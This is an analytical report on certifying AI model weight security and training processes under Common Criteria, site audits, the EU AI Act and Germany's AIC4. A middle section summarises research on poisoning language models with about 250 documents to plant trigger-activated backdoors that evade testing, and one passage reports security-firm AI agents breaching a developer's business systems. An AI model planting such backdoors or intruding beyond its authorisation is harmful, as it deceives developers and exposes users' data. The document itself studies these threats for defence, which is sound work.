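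The large size of model weights offers some protection. An attacker who could extract 32 bytes every three minutes, roughly the rate at which an attacker using EUCLEAK can record what is needed to recover one key, would take almost 18,000 years to steal 100 GB. But a thief who has the encrypted file needs only the short key that decrypts it. Smartcard experience is therefore directly useful for the chips that store this key and sign the attestation evidence. It is less useful for the accelerators, where an attacker may find a much faster way to read the decrypted weights from memory or from a connection.

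Future profiles may cover larger hardware. The ICCC 2026 conference programme includes a talk on a protection profile for chiplet systems, which combine several small chips in one package.

### A composite certificate for a weight server

A composite evaluation of a server that runs a protected model could have four layers:

| Layer | What its evaluation could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
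| Module that stores the weight key | The key resists physical extraction by an attacker with high attack potential | How other parts handle the key after its release |
| Processors and accelerators | Other software on the server cannot read the decrypted weights | Physical attacks, unless the security target includes them |
| Software that runs the model | No interface exports the weights or the key | Versions that the laboratory did not examine |
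| Key broker | It releases the key only to software and hardware on the approved list | Whether the people who approve the list make good choices |

The certificate could then state that, in one exact configuration, an attacker who controls the server's operating system would need at least a specified level of effort to obtain the weights. It could not apply the module's AVA_VAN.5 rating to the whole server, because the weights leave the module's protection as soon as the accelerators start using them. The weakest layer that handles the weights would limit the claim.

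The certificate also would not cover copies of the weights stored elsewhere, such as in a backup or on the training cluster. A customer could still train an imitation on the model's answers.

The smartcard model could make such certificates last longer. PP-0084 treats the data that the card's software manages as user data, outside the chip being evaluated, and a security target for a weight server could treat the weights file the same way. The developer could then retrain the model without changing the certified product, provided the new file ran on the same software. Changing that software would still require new evaluation work, so the developer should keep the code that handles keys and decrypted weights small and separate from features it expects to update often.

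## Evaluating the places and processes where models are trained and stored

A weight server could pass every hardware test and still run a model that somebody tampered with during training. Common Criteria addresses this kind of problem through its life-cycle requirements, the ALC class, which evaluators use to examine how a developer builds, stores, ships and repairs a product. These activities need examining because someone who interferes with development can plant weaknesses, and access to confidential designs makes weaknesses easier to find.

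The main requirements concern configuration management, development tools, the definition of the life cycle, development security, delivery and flaw remediation.

### Identifying a model and its ingredients

Configuration management is the developer's system for tracking versions and controlling changes. Common Criteria divides it into five levels. At the first level, the evaluator checks only that the product carries a unique reference matching the security target. From the third level up, the developer must show that only authorised people can change a part, and the evaluator samples the change records. From the fourth level up, automated tools must enforce these controls.

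A companion requirement determines which parts, called configuration items, the developer has to track. It also has five levels, and each adds to the list. The last column below gives possible equivalents for a training run.

| Level | Added to the list | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product and the evidence for its evaluation | The released model and its test reports |
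| 2 | The product's parts | Weights, system prompt, classifiers and their thresholds |
| 3 | The implementation representation, such as source code | Training data and their order, training code, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) |
| 4 | Reports of security flaws and their status | Reported jailbreaks and the developer's response |
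| 5 | Development tools, with versions and settings | Machine-learning framework, compilers, data filters, and any model that writes or grades training examples |

The third row is open to dispute. The training data, code and settings should count as the implementation representation, because Common Criteria defines production as the steps that turn that representation into a deliverable product, and training is such a step. A developer could argue that the weights are the implementation instead, because they are what the computer runs. But if the list left out the data, code and settings, a developer that found a bad data file could not tell which models had been trained on it.

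A chat service's reference should combine the hashes of all its parts, because a hash of the weights alone does not identify the service. Common Criteria allows a similar approach for products made of several components.

A hash of the weights does not show how the developer made them. At the fifth level of configuration management, the evaluator must determine that the documented procedures would produce a product like the one under test. The evaluator can check this for a small program by rebuilding it. Retraining a leading model would be far too expensive, and the result would probably differ slightly from the original because accelerators working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time.

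Smartcard evaluators cannot manufacture chips themselves, but they can watch production during a site visit and compare a card made in their presence with their test samples. An AI evaluator could similarly restart training from a checkpoint of their choice, replay a few hundred steps with the recorded data, and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. A close match would be good evidence that this part of the record is accurate.

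### Tools, phases and repairs

The requirement for tools is meant to keep developers from accidentally introducing vulnerabilities. It favours well-defined tools, such as a compiler for a standardised programming language. A training framework is reasonably well defined, but a model that grades training examples is not. Although the developer can record the model's exact version, no specification defines the correct grade for each example.

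The life-cycle definition describes the phases a product goes through and who is responsible for each. For a model, the phases might be data collection, filtering, pretraining (the long first stage of training, mostly on general text), fine-tuning, testing, release and retirement. The handovers between phases need the most attention. From the fourth level of configuration management, the developer must have procedures, which can include tests, for accepting an item into the next phase. A fine-tuning team might accept a checkpoint only if its hash matches the one the pretraining team signed and the model passes security tests.

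Flaw remediation covers how a developer handles reported weaknesses. The developer must track every report to its resolution, including reports from outsiders, describe the flaw well enough to reproduce it, identify a correction and inform users. The second of the three levels adds a channel for users' reports and safeguards against corrections that create new flaws.

A developer might fix a reported jailbreak with a new classifier, a change to the system prompt or further training. Further training is the riskiest of these because it can change the model's answers to unrelated questions. The developer should therefore retry the jailbreak and repeat its earlier security tests after each such fix.

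### Delivering weights to a cloud host

Delivery procedures protect a finished product on its way to the customer. The evaluator checks that the developer has adequate procedures and uses them, perhaps by ordering the product through normal channels or requesting a trial delivery. If the developer claims that the product resists strong attackers, the delivery process should resist them too.

A chat company sends its weights from the training cluster to a cloud host, never to customers. The host is not clearly one of the company's development sites. The Common Criteria delivery requirement is better read as applying to this transfer, because delivery procedures should cover every stage between the production environment and the place of installation. A developer might argue that the requirement does not apply, because Common Criteria treats transport between development sites as part of development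 security.

To deliver weights, the developer would encrypt the file and sign its hash, and the receiving server would check the signature before loading the model. The developer would release the decryption key separately, using remote attestation. An evaluator could try sending altered and outdated files, as in the draft tests for a weight enclave.

### What evaluators look for on site

Development security covers the physical, technical, procedural and personnel measures that protect a product while the developer is making it. At the second of its two levels, the developer must also justify why these measures are strong enough against the attacker the product is claimed to resist. Evaluators visit the site to watch the measures in use, read records and interview staff. They should consult the certification body before deciding to skip the visit.

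Common Criteria leaves evaluators to decide which measures are enough. For smartcards and similar devices, ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) supplies a common set, based on an attacker with high attack potential. Developers can replace or omit a measure only if they justify it. The measures include:

- a barrier that detects intruders and another that delays them for longer than guards take to arrive
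- background checks on staff and contractors, within local law
- two authorised people present for any work with the most critical material
- escorts for visitors
- hashes or signatures that reveal changes to data in transit
- inspection of parts from untrusted sources, if altering those parts could compromise the product.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a site to pass evaluation. The web page for ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024) lists a second version, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that now applies.

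Much of the 2023 text would suit an AI developer. If a site handles only electronic data, the delaying barrier may be logical, such as a development network with strong logins and no product data on local drives. An ordinary research office could meet that condition. The two-person rule is harder to apply because thousands of automated jobs may read the weights during training, and nobody can watch each one. It makes more sense for rare actions, such as exporting the weights or approving a new data source. The draft SL5 standard sets stricter rules for the buildings.

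### Reusing the evaluation of a site

Repeating site visits for every product is expensive, especially if a developer works in several countries. Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007) explains how a laboratory can evaluate a site once, without reference to any particular product, so that later evaluations can reuse the result. The process has three stages:

1. The site's operator writes a site security target. Its threats might include an employee who maliciously changes source code or a cleaner who steals design documents. It contains life-cycle requirements but no security functional requirements.
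2. A laboratory evaluates the site, and a certification body issues a certificate.
3. During a product evaluation, an evaluator "splices" the relevant sites together. This means checking that they fit the product's life-cycle definition, that together they meet its requirements, and that each assumed an attacker at least as strong as the product's.

The chat service's cloud host may refuse to show its documents to a customer's laboratory. The cloud company could instead hire its own laboratory and obtain a site certificate that many AI developers could reuse. Data centres are already eligible for *Site Certification*, a scheme run by the Dutch certification body TrustCB.

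Laboratories pass on their findings in a site technical audit report. ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025) describes this report as a way to reuse evidence across similar products, laboratories and certification bodies. The EU's certification scheme does not define site certificates. But according to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities have accepted each other's audit reports for more than a decade under an informal agreement. TrustCB, which has a commercial interest in saying so, expects this to continue.

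A data centre's certificate might show that the operator controls who enters the building and who replaces a failed drive, but an AI developer using the data centre would still need its own evaluation of how it chooses data and approves changes to the training code.

### The G7's bill of materials for AI

Developers can also keep better records without a Common Criteria evaluation. A software bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) announced in May that a G7 cybersecurity working group had adopted minimum requirements for an AI version, which the Italian and German agencies had negotiated. The AI version maps a system's components, their dependencies and its supply chain, so that organisations can respond faster to vulnerabilities and breaches.

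A bill of materials helps establish what went into a model. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains malicious files, a developer with complete bills of materials can quickly find out which of its models used that dataset. Each entry has to be precise enough to identify a single dataset, as a hash does, because a description like "Web pages collected in March" could fit many collections.

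An inventory does not prove its own accuracy. Configuration management adds evidence that nobody can change an item without authorisation, and an evaluator samples that evidence. Even an accurate inventory would list a poisoned file under its correct name and hash. ANSSI describes the G7 document as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect, which is much looser than a requirement that a laboratory could use to fail a product.

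### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour. It may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned numbers).

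The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked reliably at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

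A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is fairly harmless. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the largest commercial models, but they give developers little reason to rely on size for protection.

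### What a site audit could have caught

A site audit's chance of catching the poison depends on how it got into the data.

| Route | Relevant control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An employee adds documents to the approved dataset | Change control, hashes and a second approver | A good chance of detection, unless the employee can bypass the controls or the approver is an accomplice |
| A contractor supplies poisoned examples for fine-tuning | Vetting, a site audit of the contractor and acceptance tests | Some chance, since these datasets are smaller and easier to inspect |
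| An outsider puts the documents on public web pages | Inspection of material from untrusted sources | Little chance if people inspect samples; otherwise it depends on automated filters |

In the last case, the developer downloads the poisoned file without anyone entering the site or breaking its rules. The configuration system then protects that file from any later change.

Inspecting samples by hand would hardly help. The largest models in the experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were equally long, the dataset would contain about 155 million documents, and roughly one in 620,000 would be poisoned. An inspector would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, which would take more than 15 years of full-time work at a minute per document.

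An automated filter can read everything and might easily notice gibberish, but it would have more trouble with fluent documents written to look harmless. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating whether content planted on web pages survives crawling, text extraction and filtering to reach the training data. An evaluator could use the same idea to test a developer's filters instead of just confirming that they exist.

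Testing the finished model does not reliably reveal poisoning either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, after every later stage of training, poisoned models produced the planted output in 0.0% of cases when given ordinary requests for computer commands. They were also as capable as clean models. A laboratory could run thousands of such prompts and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had not been poisoned.

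Guessing a backdoor's trigger is impractical if the attacker chose it well. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and trying them all at a million a second would take four and a half years. Trying a string close to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tested backdoors with triggers that looked similar to the real ones, the backdoors mostly did not activate.

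### Two incidents in October 2026

Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

ENISA's 2023 requirements prohibit unauthorised audio recording in secure areas. An auditor could check that the rule exists and that staff know it, but these checks may not identify someone willing to break it. The requirements also apply only to places where people develop the product, and an executive conference room might not count as one. It probably should if executives discuss confidential designs there.

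In the other incident, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

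An audit limited to the training cluster would not have examined these business systems. That limit could be reasonable if nobody can get from the business systems to the cluster, but the incident does not show whether anyone can, because Anthropic's statement covers what the intruders reached, not what they could have reached with more time. Under Common Criteria's higher level of development security, evaluators should test technical protections by independently trying to get past them. They could test this at an AI developer by starting with an ordinary business account and trying to reach the weights.

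Developers' own AI agents now work inside these environments too, so access rules and audits have to cover them as well as staff.

### Cloud services and language models at chip design sites

The chip industry is asking how strict site rules can accommodate newer ways of working. The programme for ICCC's 2026 conference includes a talk by Dan O'Loughlin, a vice president at the chip company Qualcomm, on how to use cloud services and large language models securely in high-assurance design environments. Alireza Rohani of TrustCB was due to speak on certifying modern development environments.

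Existing guidance makes it difficult to justify using a hosted language model in chip design. One argument Common Criteria suggests for strong development security is that the developer keeps the design on an isolated system with only the software it needs. A chip maker that sends parts of a design to a hosted model can no longer make this argument. Version control is also a problem, because the strictest configuration list must name the version and settings of each development tool, and the provider may change the model without the chip maker's approval.

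Running a fixed model on the isolated network would avoid both problems, though the chip maker might have to use a less capable model. The chip maker would still have to treat the model's suggestions as untrusted input, since a poisoned model could insert a weakness into the design. A compromise at this stage could affect every server that later uses the chips to protect model weights.

A complete ban would also leave some flaws undetected if language models help engineers find ones that people miss. Certification bodies could first allow the models for tasks whose results other tools can check, such as writing tests, before letting them change security circuits.

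### Weighing process evidence against product tests

Process evidence is most useful for threats that leave no visible sign in the finished model. A signed chain of hashes can show that someone replaced a checkpoint, even if the substitute behaves normally in every test. Product tests are better for judging how well a safeguard works, because good procedures do not guarantee that it works well.

Site audits can, to some extent, reward good paperwork, because evaluators see a site for a few days, examine samples of its records, and interview people who know they are being assessed. Tests of the process itself would be harder to prepare for. For example, with the developer's consent, an evaluator could plant 250 harmless marked documents in each source of training data without telling the staff who run the filters, then count how many reach the final dataset. The developer would remove those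 documents before training.

The count would need careful interpretation. If a filter removed 80% of the 250 documents, 50 would remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. But an attacker who expected this could plant 1,250 so that 250 remained. Needing five times as many documents is a considerable obstacle if each one requires its own hacked website, but a minor one if a script can post them all.

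## European certification schemes and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

A cybersecurity certificate can also help an AI company comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's presumption of conformity, authorities assume that a certified system meets the legal requirements its certificate covers. The company does not have to prove those points again, although an authority can still challenge them if it has contrary evidence.

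### How a certificate counts towards Article 15

The presumption applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants or identifying people from a distance by their faces.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, such systems must be accurate, robust and secure. To be secure, a system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must also take measures against five problems specific to AI:

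- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

Article 15 sets no attack potential, failure rate or test. It only requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider cannot easily tell how much is enough. A certificate could settle part of that question. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* sets out the conditions, which amount to three steps:

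1. The EU adopts a certification scheme under its Cybersecurity Act and publishes the reference in its Official Journal.
2. The provider has its system certified under that scheme or, if the scheme allows it, issues its own statement of conformity.
3. Authorities presume that the system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers them.

A cybersecurity certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, as the recital confirms (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 122*). Robustness can be hard to separate from security. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural causes of error, such as a change in the kind of data a model receives, from adversarial ones. For example, a face recogniser that fails in fog has a robustness problem, while one that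 fails when somebody wears specially printed glasses has a security problem.

### What EUCC offers AI products

EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, has applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) allows three assurance levels, but EUCC uses only the upper two. The scheme's regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) ties each of these two levels to the depth of the vulnerability analysis.

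| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | Who issues the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 | An accredited certification body, which may be private |
| High | AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | The national cybersecurity certification authority, or a body acting with its approval |

Products with a "high" certificate can differ widely in how well they resist attack. A product evaluated at AVA_VAN.3 has to resist attacks that score up to 13 points. The enclave engineer's hypothetical theft of model weights scored 15, so a product open to that attack could still get a "high" certificate. Buyers should therefore look for the AVA_VAN number.

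An AI developer can already apply for an EUCC certificate using its own security target. The top two levels of vulnerability analysis are harder to get, because EUCC normally reserves them for products that belong to a listed technical domain or follow a listed protection profile. The two listed domains cover smartcards and similar devices, and hardware with a protective casing, but not AI models. For now, AI companies can get stronger EUCC certificates for the chips and key stores around a model than for the model itself. A suitable protection profile, perhaps developed from the one CLR Labs proposes, could make the top levels available for models.

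Older certificates do not help with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Huawei's MindSpore evaluation would correspond to EUCC's "substantial" level, since EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2, but the Dutch scheme issued that certificate in 2022, before EUCC existed.

### The missing schemes and the revised Cybersecurity Act

A scheme for cloud services would suit hosted AI better than EUCC does. The Commission requested one in 2019 and ENISA published a draft in 2020, but governments argued about whether the strictest level should exclude cloud companies subject to foreign law. The EU had not adopted the scheme as of January 2026.

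The EU has no certification scheme specifically for AI either. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the European Commission promises more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market and a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI. The Commission's summary of the plan does not mention certification.

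On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. According to JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, certification would stay voluntary for now, and new schemes would get a default timeline of 12 months. EUCC took about four and a half years from the Commission's request to adoption.

The proposal would also let an organisation certify its overall "cyber posture" to gain a presumption of conformity with NIS2, the EU's law on the security of important organisations, and with other EU laws. This could matter for model weights, because a posture certificate could cover the vetting, guarded buildings and supplier checks that evaluators mostly have to assume are in place when they certify a product. Its value would depend on which attackers the scheme was designed to counter.

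### The route through harmonised standards

Most providers will probably rely on harmonised standards instead of certificates. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out a fixed sequence for providers: describing the system's circumstances and assets, identifying vulnerabilities and threats, deciding which risks matter, choosing measures, testing them and documenting the result. For each of the five problems in Article 15, it lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Another clause deals with generative AI. The testing chapter covers poisoning,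 adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red-teaming.

The draft standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it has little room for pass thresholds suited to every kind of AI system. A provider may also replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. As a result, two providers could follow the standard and end up with quite different protection.

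The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover the conventional security of servers and networks. EUCC is strong in this area, so an EUCC certificate for the hardware would complement conformity with prEN 18282 for the model.

CEN-CENELEC planned to publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027, after a public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, a gap in the poisoning tests that a reviewer reported during the enquiry would remain in the first edition.

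Publishing a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The quality management standard EN 18286 went to enquiry in late 2025 and gained that legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, moves at the same pace, it would be ready around spring 2027.

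That would be in time, because lawmakers have postponed the deadline. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites late standards as one reason for the postponement.

| High-risk systems | Original date for Article 15 | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

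A system type already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 42 was not postponed, so a provider can already obtain certificates for a requirement that does not yet apply to it.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. A high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The EU declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*.

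The third condition removes most of the shortcut's benefit, because the declaration has to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A manufacturer that encrypts connections and issues security updates promptly must still address poisoned training data. The Digital Omnibus copied this route into Article 42 without the words "in so far as", but its recitals keep the limit and state that the relationship between the two laws should not change.

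According to Hannes Snellman, this provision starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to biometric systems. An EUCC certificate can also support a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, but only for the requirements the certificate covers.

### A face-recognition gate with a certified chip

Suppose a company sells a gate for office buildings. Its cameras recognise people as they walk through without stopping, by comparing their faces with lists of staff and banned visitors. A secure chip holds the keys that encrypt the stored face templates and the key that checks software updates. The chip is the only part of the gate with a certificate, which is an EUCC certificate at the "high" assurance level with AVA_VAN.5. The chip is a respectable choice because the rules for EU digital identity wallets, published on EUR-Lex, use EAL4 and AVA_VAN.5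 as the benchmark for hardware that protects keys.

The company should first check whether the gate is high-risk. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced with the July amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. A gate that matches each face to the badge its owner presents would therefore normally fall outside Article 15. Article 15 probably does cover the walk-through gate, because it identifies people without their active involvement.

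Another difficulty is that Article 42 refers to certified AI systems, whereas this company has certified only a component of one. On a strict reading, the presumption does not apply and the certificate is merely good evidence. The table is based on the more generous reading, that the certificate counts for whatever the chip does within the gate.

| Part of Article 15 | Example at the gate | How far the presumption reaches |
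|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | The gate confuses two employees in poor light | Not at all; these are not cybersecurity requirements |
| Resistance to outsiders | A thief opens the gate and tries to read its keys | It covers the attack on the chip, but not one on the cameras or the main processor |
| Data poisoning | Someone adds mislabelled photographs to the training data | Not at all |
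| Model poisoning | The company builds on a downloaded face model with a backdoor | Not at all; a valid signature shows only that nobody changed the file after signing |
| Adversarial examples | A banned visitor wears printed glasses and passes as an employee | Not at all |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker reconstructs an employee's face from the gate's match scores | It covers theft of the template keys from the chip, but not this attack |
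| Model flaws | The recogniser accepts almost anyone in a certain type of hat | Not at all |

The certificate therefore satisfies a small part of the cybersecurity requirement and almost none of the AI-specific part. The Spanish AI supervisory agency's guide to Article 15 (AESIA, 2025) makes a similar distinction, covering AI-specific attacks and leaving general security to other standards. One of its two worked examples is a system for recording attendance at work. The guide includes attacks that measure power use or emissions. A certificate like this one covers such attacks on the chip, but not on the processor that runs the face recogniser.

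The company could extend the presumption of conformity by certifying the whole gate. The security target could then include limits on how many fakes the gate accepts, as in the biometric module, and a test with printed glasses. Life-cycle requirements could cover access to the training data, but not poisoning of the data at its source.

The remaining gaps also affect who assesses the gate. A provider of biometric identification may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor designated under the Act, must examine the system. If prEN 18282 is late, the chip's certificate will not exempt the company from that examination.

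### General-purpose models follow a different rule

Article 55 of the AI Act covers weight security at the leading AI developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These models include, by default, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 42's presumption of conformity applies only to high-risk systems, so a developer with an EUCC certificate for a weight server would not be presumed to comply with Article 55.

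Developers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) instead. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. The Code's measures cover protecting unreleased weights, hardening the interfaces that give access to them, and guarding against insiders. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

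The Digital Omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find the signatory's protection inadequate. A harmonised standard for Article 55 could give that presumption. Until one exists, an EUCC evaluation of a weight server would be useful evidence that a signatory had achieved part of its security goal.

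If a company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, Article 55 applies to the model's developer and Article 15 to the tool's provider.

### Whether the presumption rewards real security

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE supports wider use of presumptions. Its *Cybersecurity Act review* (2026) argues that they can reduce duplication and simplify compliance if the EU implements them well. This argument is persuasive for the gate's chip, because a laboratory has already spent months attacking the chip and a second assessor would probably learn little by starting again.

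Others doubt that certification can keep up. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) mentions longstanding criticism of EU certification as slow and burdensome, which the proposed 12-month timeline is meant to address. A faster scheme would still face Patel's objection that lists of tests are poorly suited to learned functions. AESIA warns providers not to treat its guide as a complete list of threats, and a certificate based on last year's attacks could similarly miss newer ones.

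The people who write harmonised standards have considerable influence, because their choice of tests helps decide what satisfies the law. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

If authorities apply the words "in so far as" strictly, a provider should not be able to use a badly fitting certificate to excuse a weak AI system. Providers' incentives are a harder problem. A provider gets the presumption of conformity most cheaply for parts that laboratories already know how to test, so it may spend its certification budget on the chip and write a few pages of justification about data poisoning.

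Authorities would find strict application easier if each certificate came with a table linking its functional requirements to the parts of Article 15. The draft standard prEN 18282 has an annex that does this for its own requirements. For the gate, the table would have two partly filled rows, and a buyer could see at once that nobody had tested it against the printed glasses.

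## Germany's AI cloud criteria and attestation audits

The EU still has no certification scheme for AI services, but in February 2021 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published security criteria for them, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*. AIC4 uses attestation audits rather than laboratory certification of products. An auditor examines the provider's controls, which are the measures and procedures it uses to manage risks, and gives an opinion on whether they meet the criteria.

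### From cloud criteria to AI criteria

AIC4 extends C5, an older catalogue for cloud services in general. The accounting firm PwC developed C5 for the agency in 2015 and later audited Alibaba Cloud against it, according to PwC's *Alibaba Cloud receives C5 attestation for its Cloud services* (2018).

BSI leaves the audits to accounting firms, and its president gives two reasons in the foreword to *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020). Providers build their clouds so differently that individual measures are hard to standardise, although people can agree on common goals. A single national authority would also struggle to audit services that operate worldwide.

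C5 covers matters such as staff, buildings, encryption and suppliers. AIC4 adds only what is specific to machine learning, in seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. It covers bias only where bias affects information security.

C5 already requires a provider to manage risks systematically. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* adds criterion SR-02, on security and robustness, which requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in that work. The provider must analyse these attacks, including those that extract data from a model, and put appropriate safeguards in place. BSI's explanation gives no attack potential or tolerable failure rate, so two providers could meet the criterion with very different levels of protection.

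BSI considers it an open question how far anyone can audit the robustness of AI. It told a conference that the necessary methods and tools either did not exist or were not yet practical enough (BSI, 2023). AIC4 therefore relies on transparency. Providers have to analyse what could happen if their model is not robust, take measures to make it more robust, and describe the remaining limitations in the audit report.

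The catalogue also predates today's chat services. It does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models.

### From system description to opinion

Suppose the company with the online chat service wants an AIC4 report. The audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The company describes the service, its controls and the surrounding conditions, such as which country's courts have jurisdiction. It also lists the controls that customers must operate themselves.
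2. The company and the auditor agree on the scope. In a C5 audit, they also decide whether to go beyond the basic criteria, which are for information with normal protection needs.
3. The auditor judges whether the controls are suitable, meaning that they would meet the criteria with reasonable assurance if they worked as described.
4. The auditor checks whether the company has actually put the controls in place, for instance by inspecting settings and records.
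5. The auditor writes a report containing the opinion, the controls and the tests.

C5 allows two kinds of audit. In a direct audit, the auditor examines the service against the criteria and reports the facts. In the other kind, the company's management first makes a written statement about its controls, and the auditor checks the statement for material errors, including misleading generalisations and missing facts that customers need.

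A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitable and in place on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. If a chat company limits the number of messages per account, a Type 1 auditor could confirm that the limit was active on that date. A Type 2 auditor would also look for evidence that it stayed active throughout the period. Cloud services in German health care have needed a Type 2 C5 report since 1 July 2025, according to Rödl & Partner (2025).

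HKKG's *Prüfungsurteil* (2026), an audit opinion on the Polish cloud provider CloudFerro, has the scope of a Type 1 report. The auditors found CloudFerro's controls for the basic C5 criteria suitable and in place on 27 February 2026, and signed the opinion on 26 June. They warn that applying their findings to a later date could lead to false conclusions, because the provider may have changed its controls. A company that replaced its model every month would have done so about four times between the date the audit covered and the signing of the opinion.

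### Which services have a report

C5 reports are common among large cloud providers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a 2025 Type 2 report covering 183 services and a Type 1 report covering 69 services in its newer European Sovereign Cloud. Starting with Type 1 makes sense for a new cloud, which has little operating history to audit.

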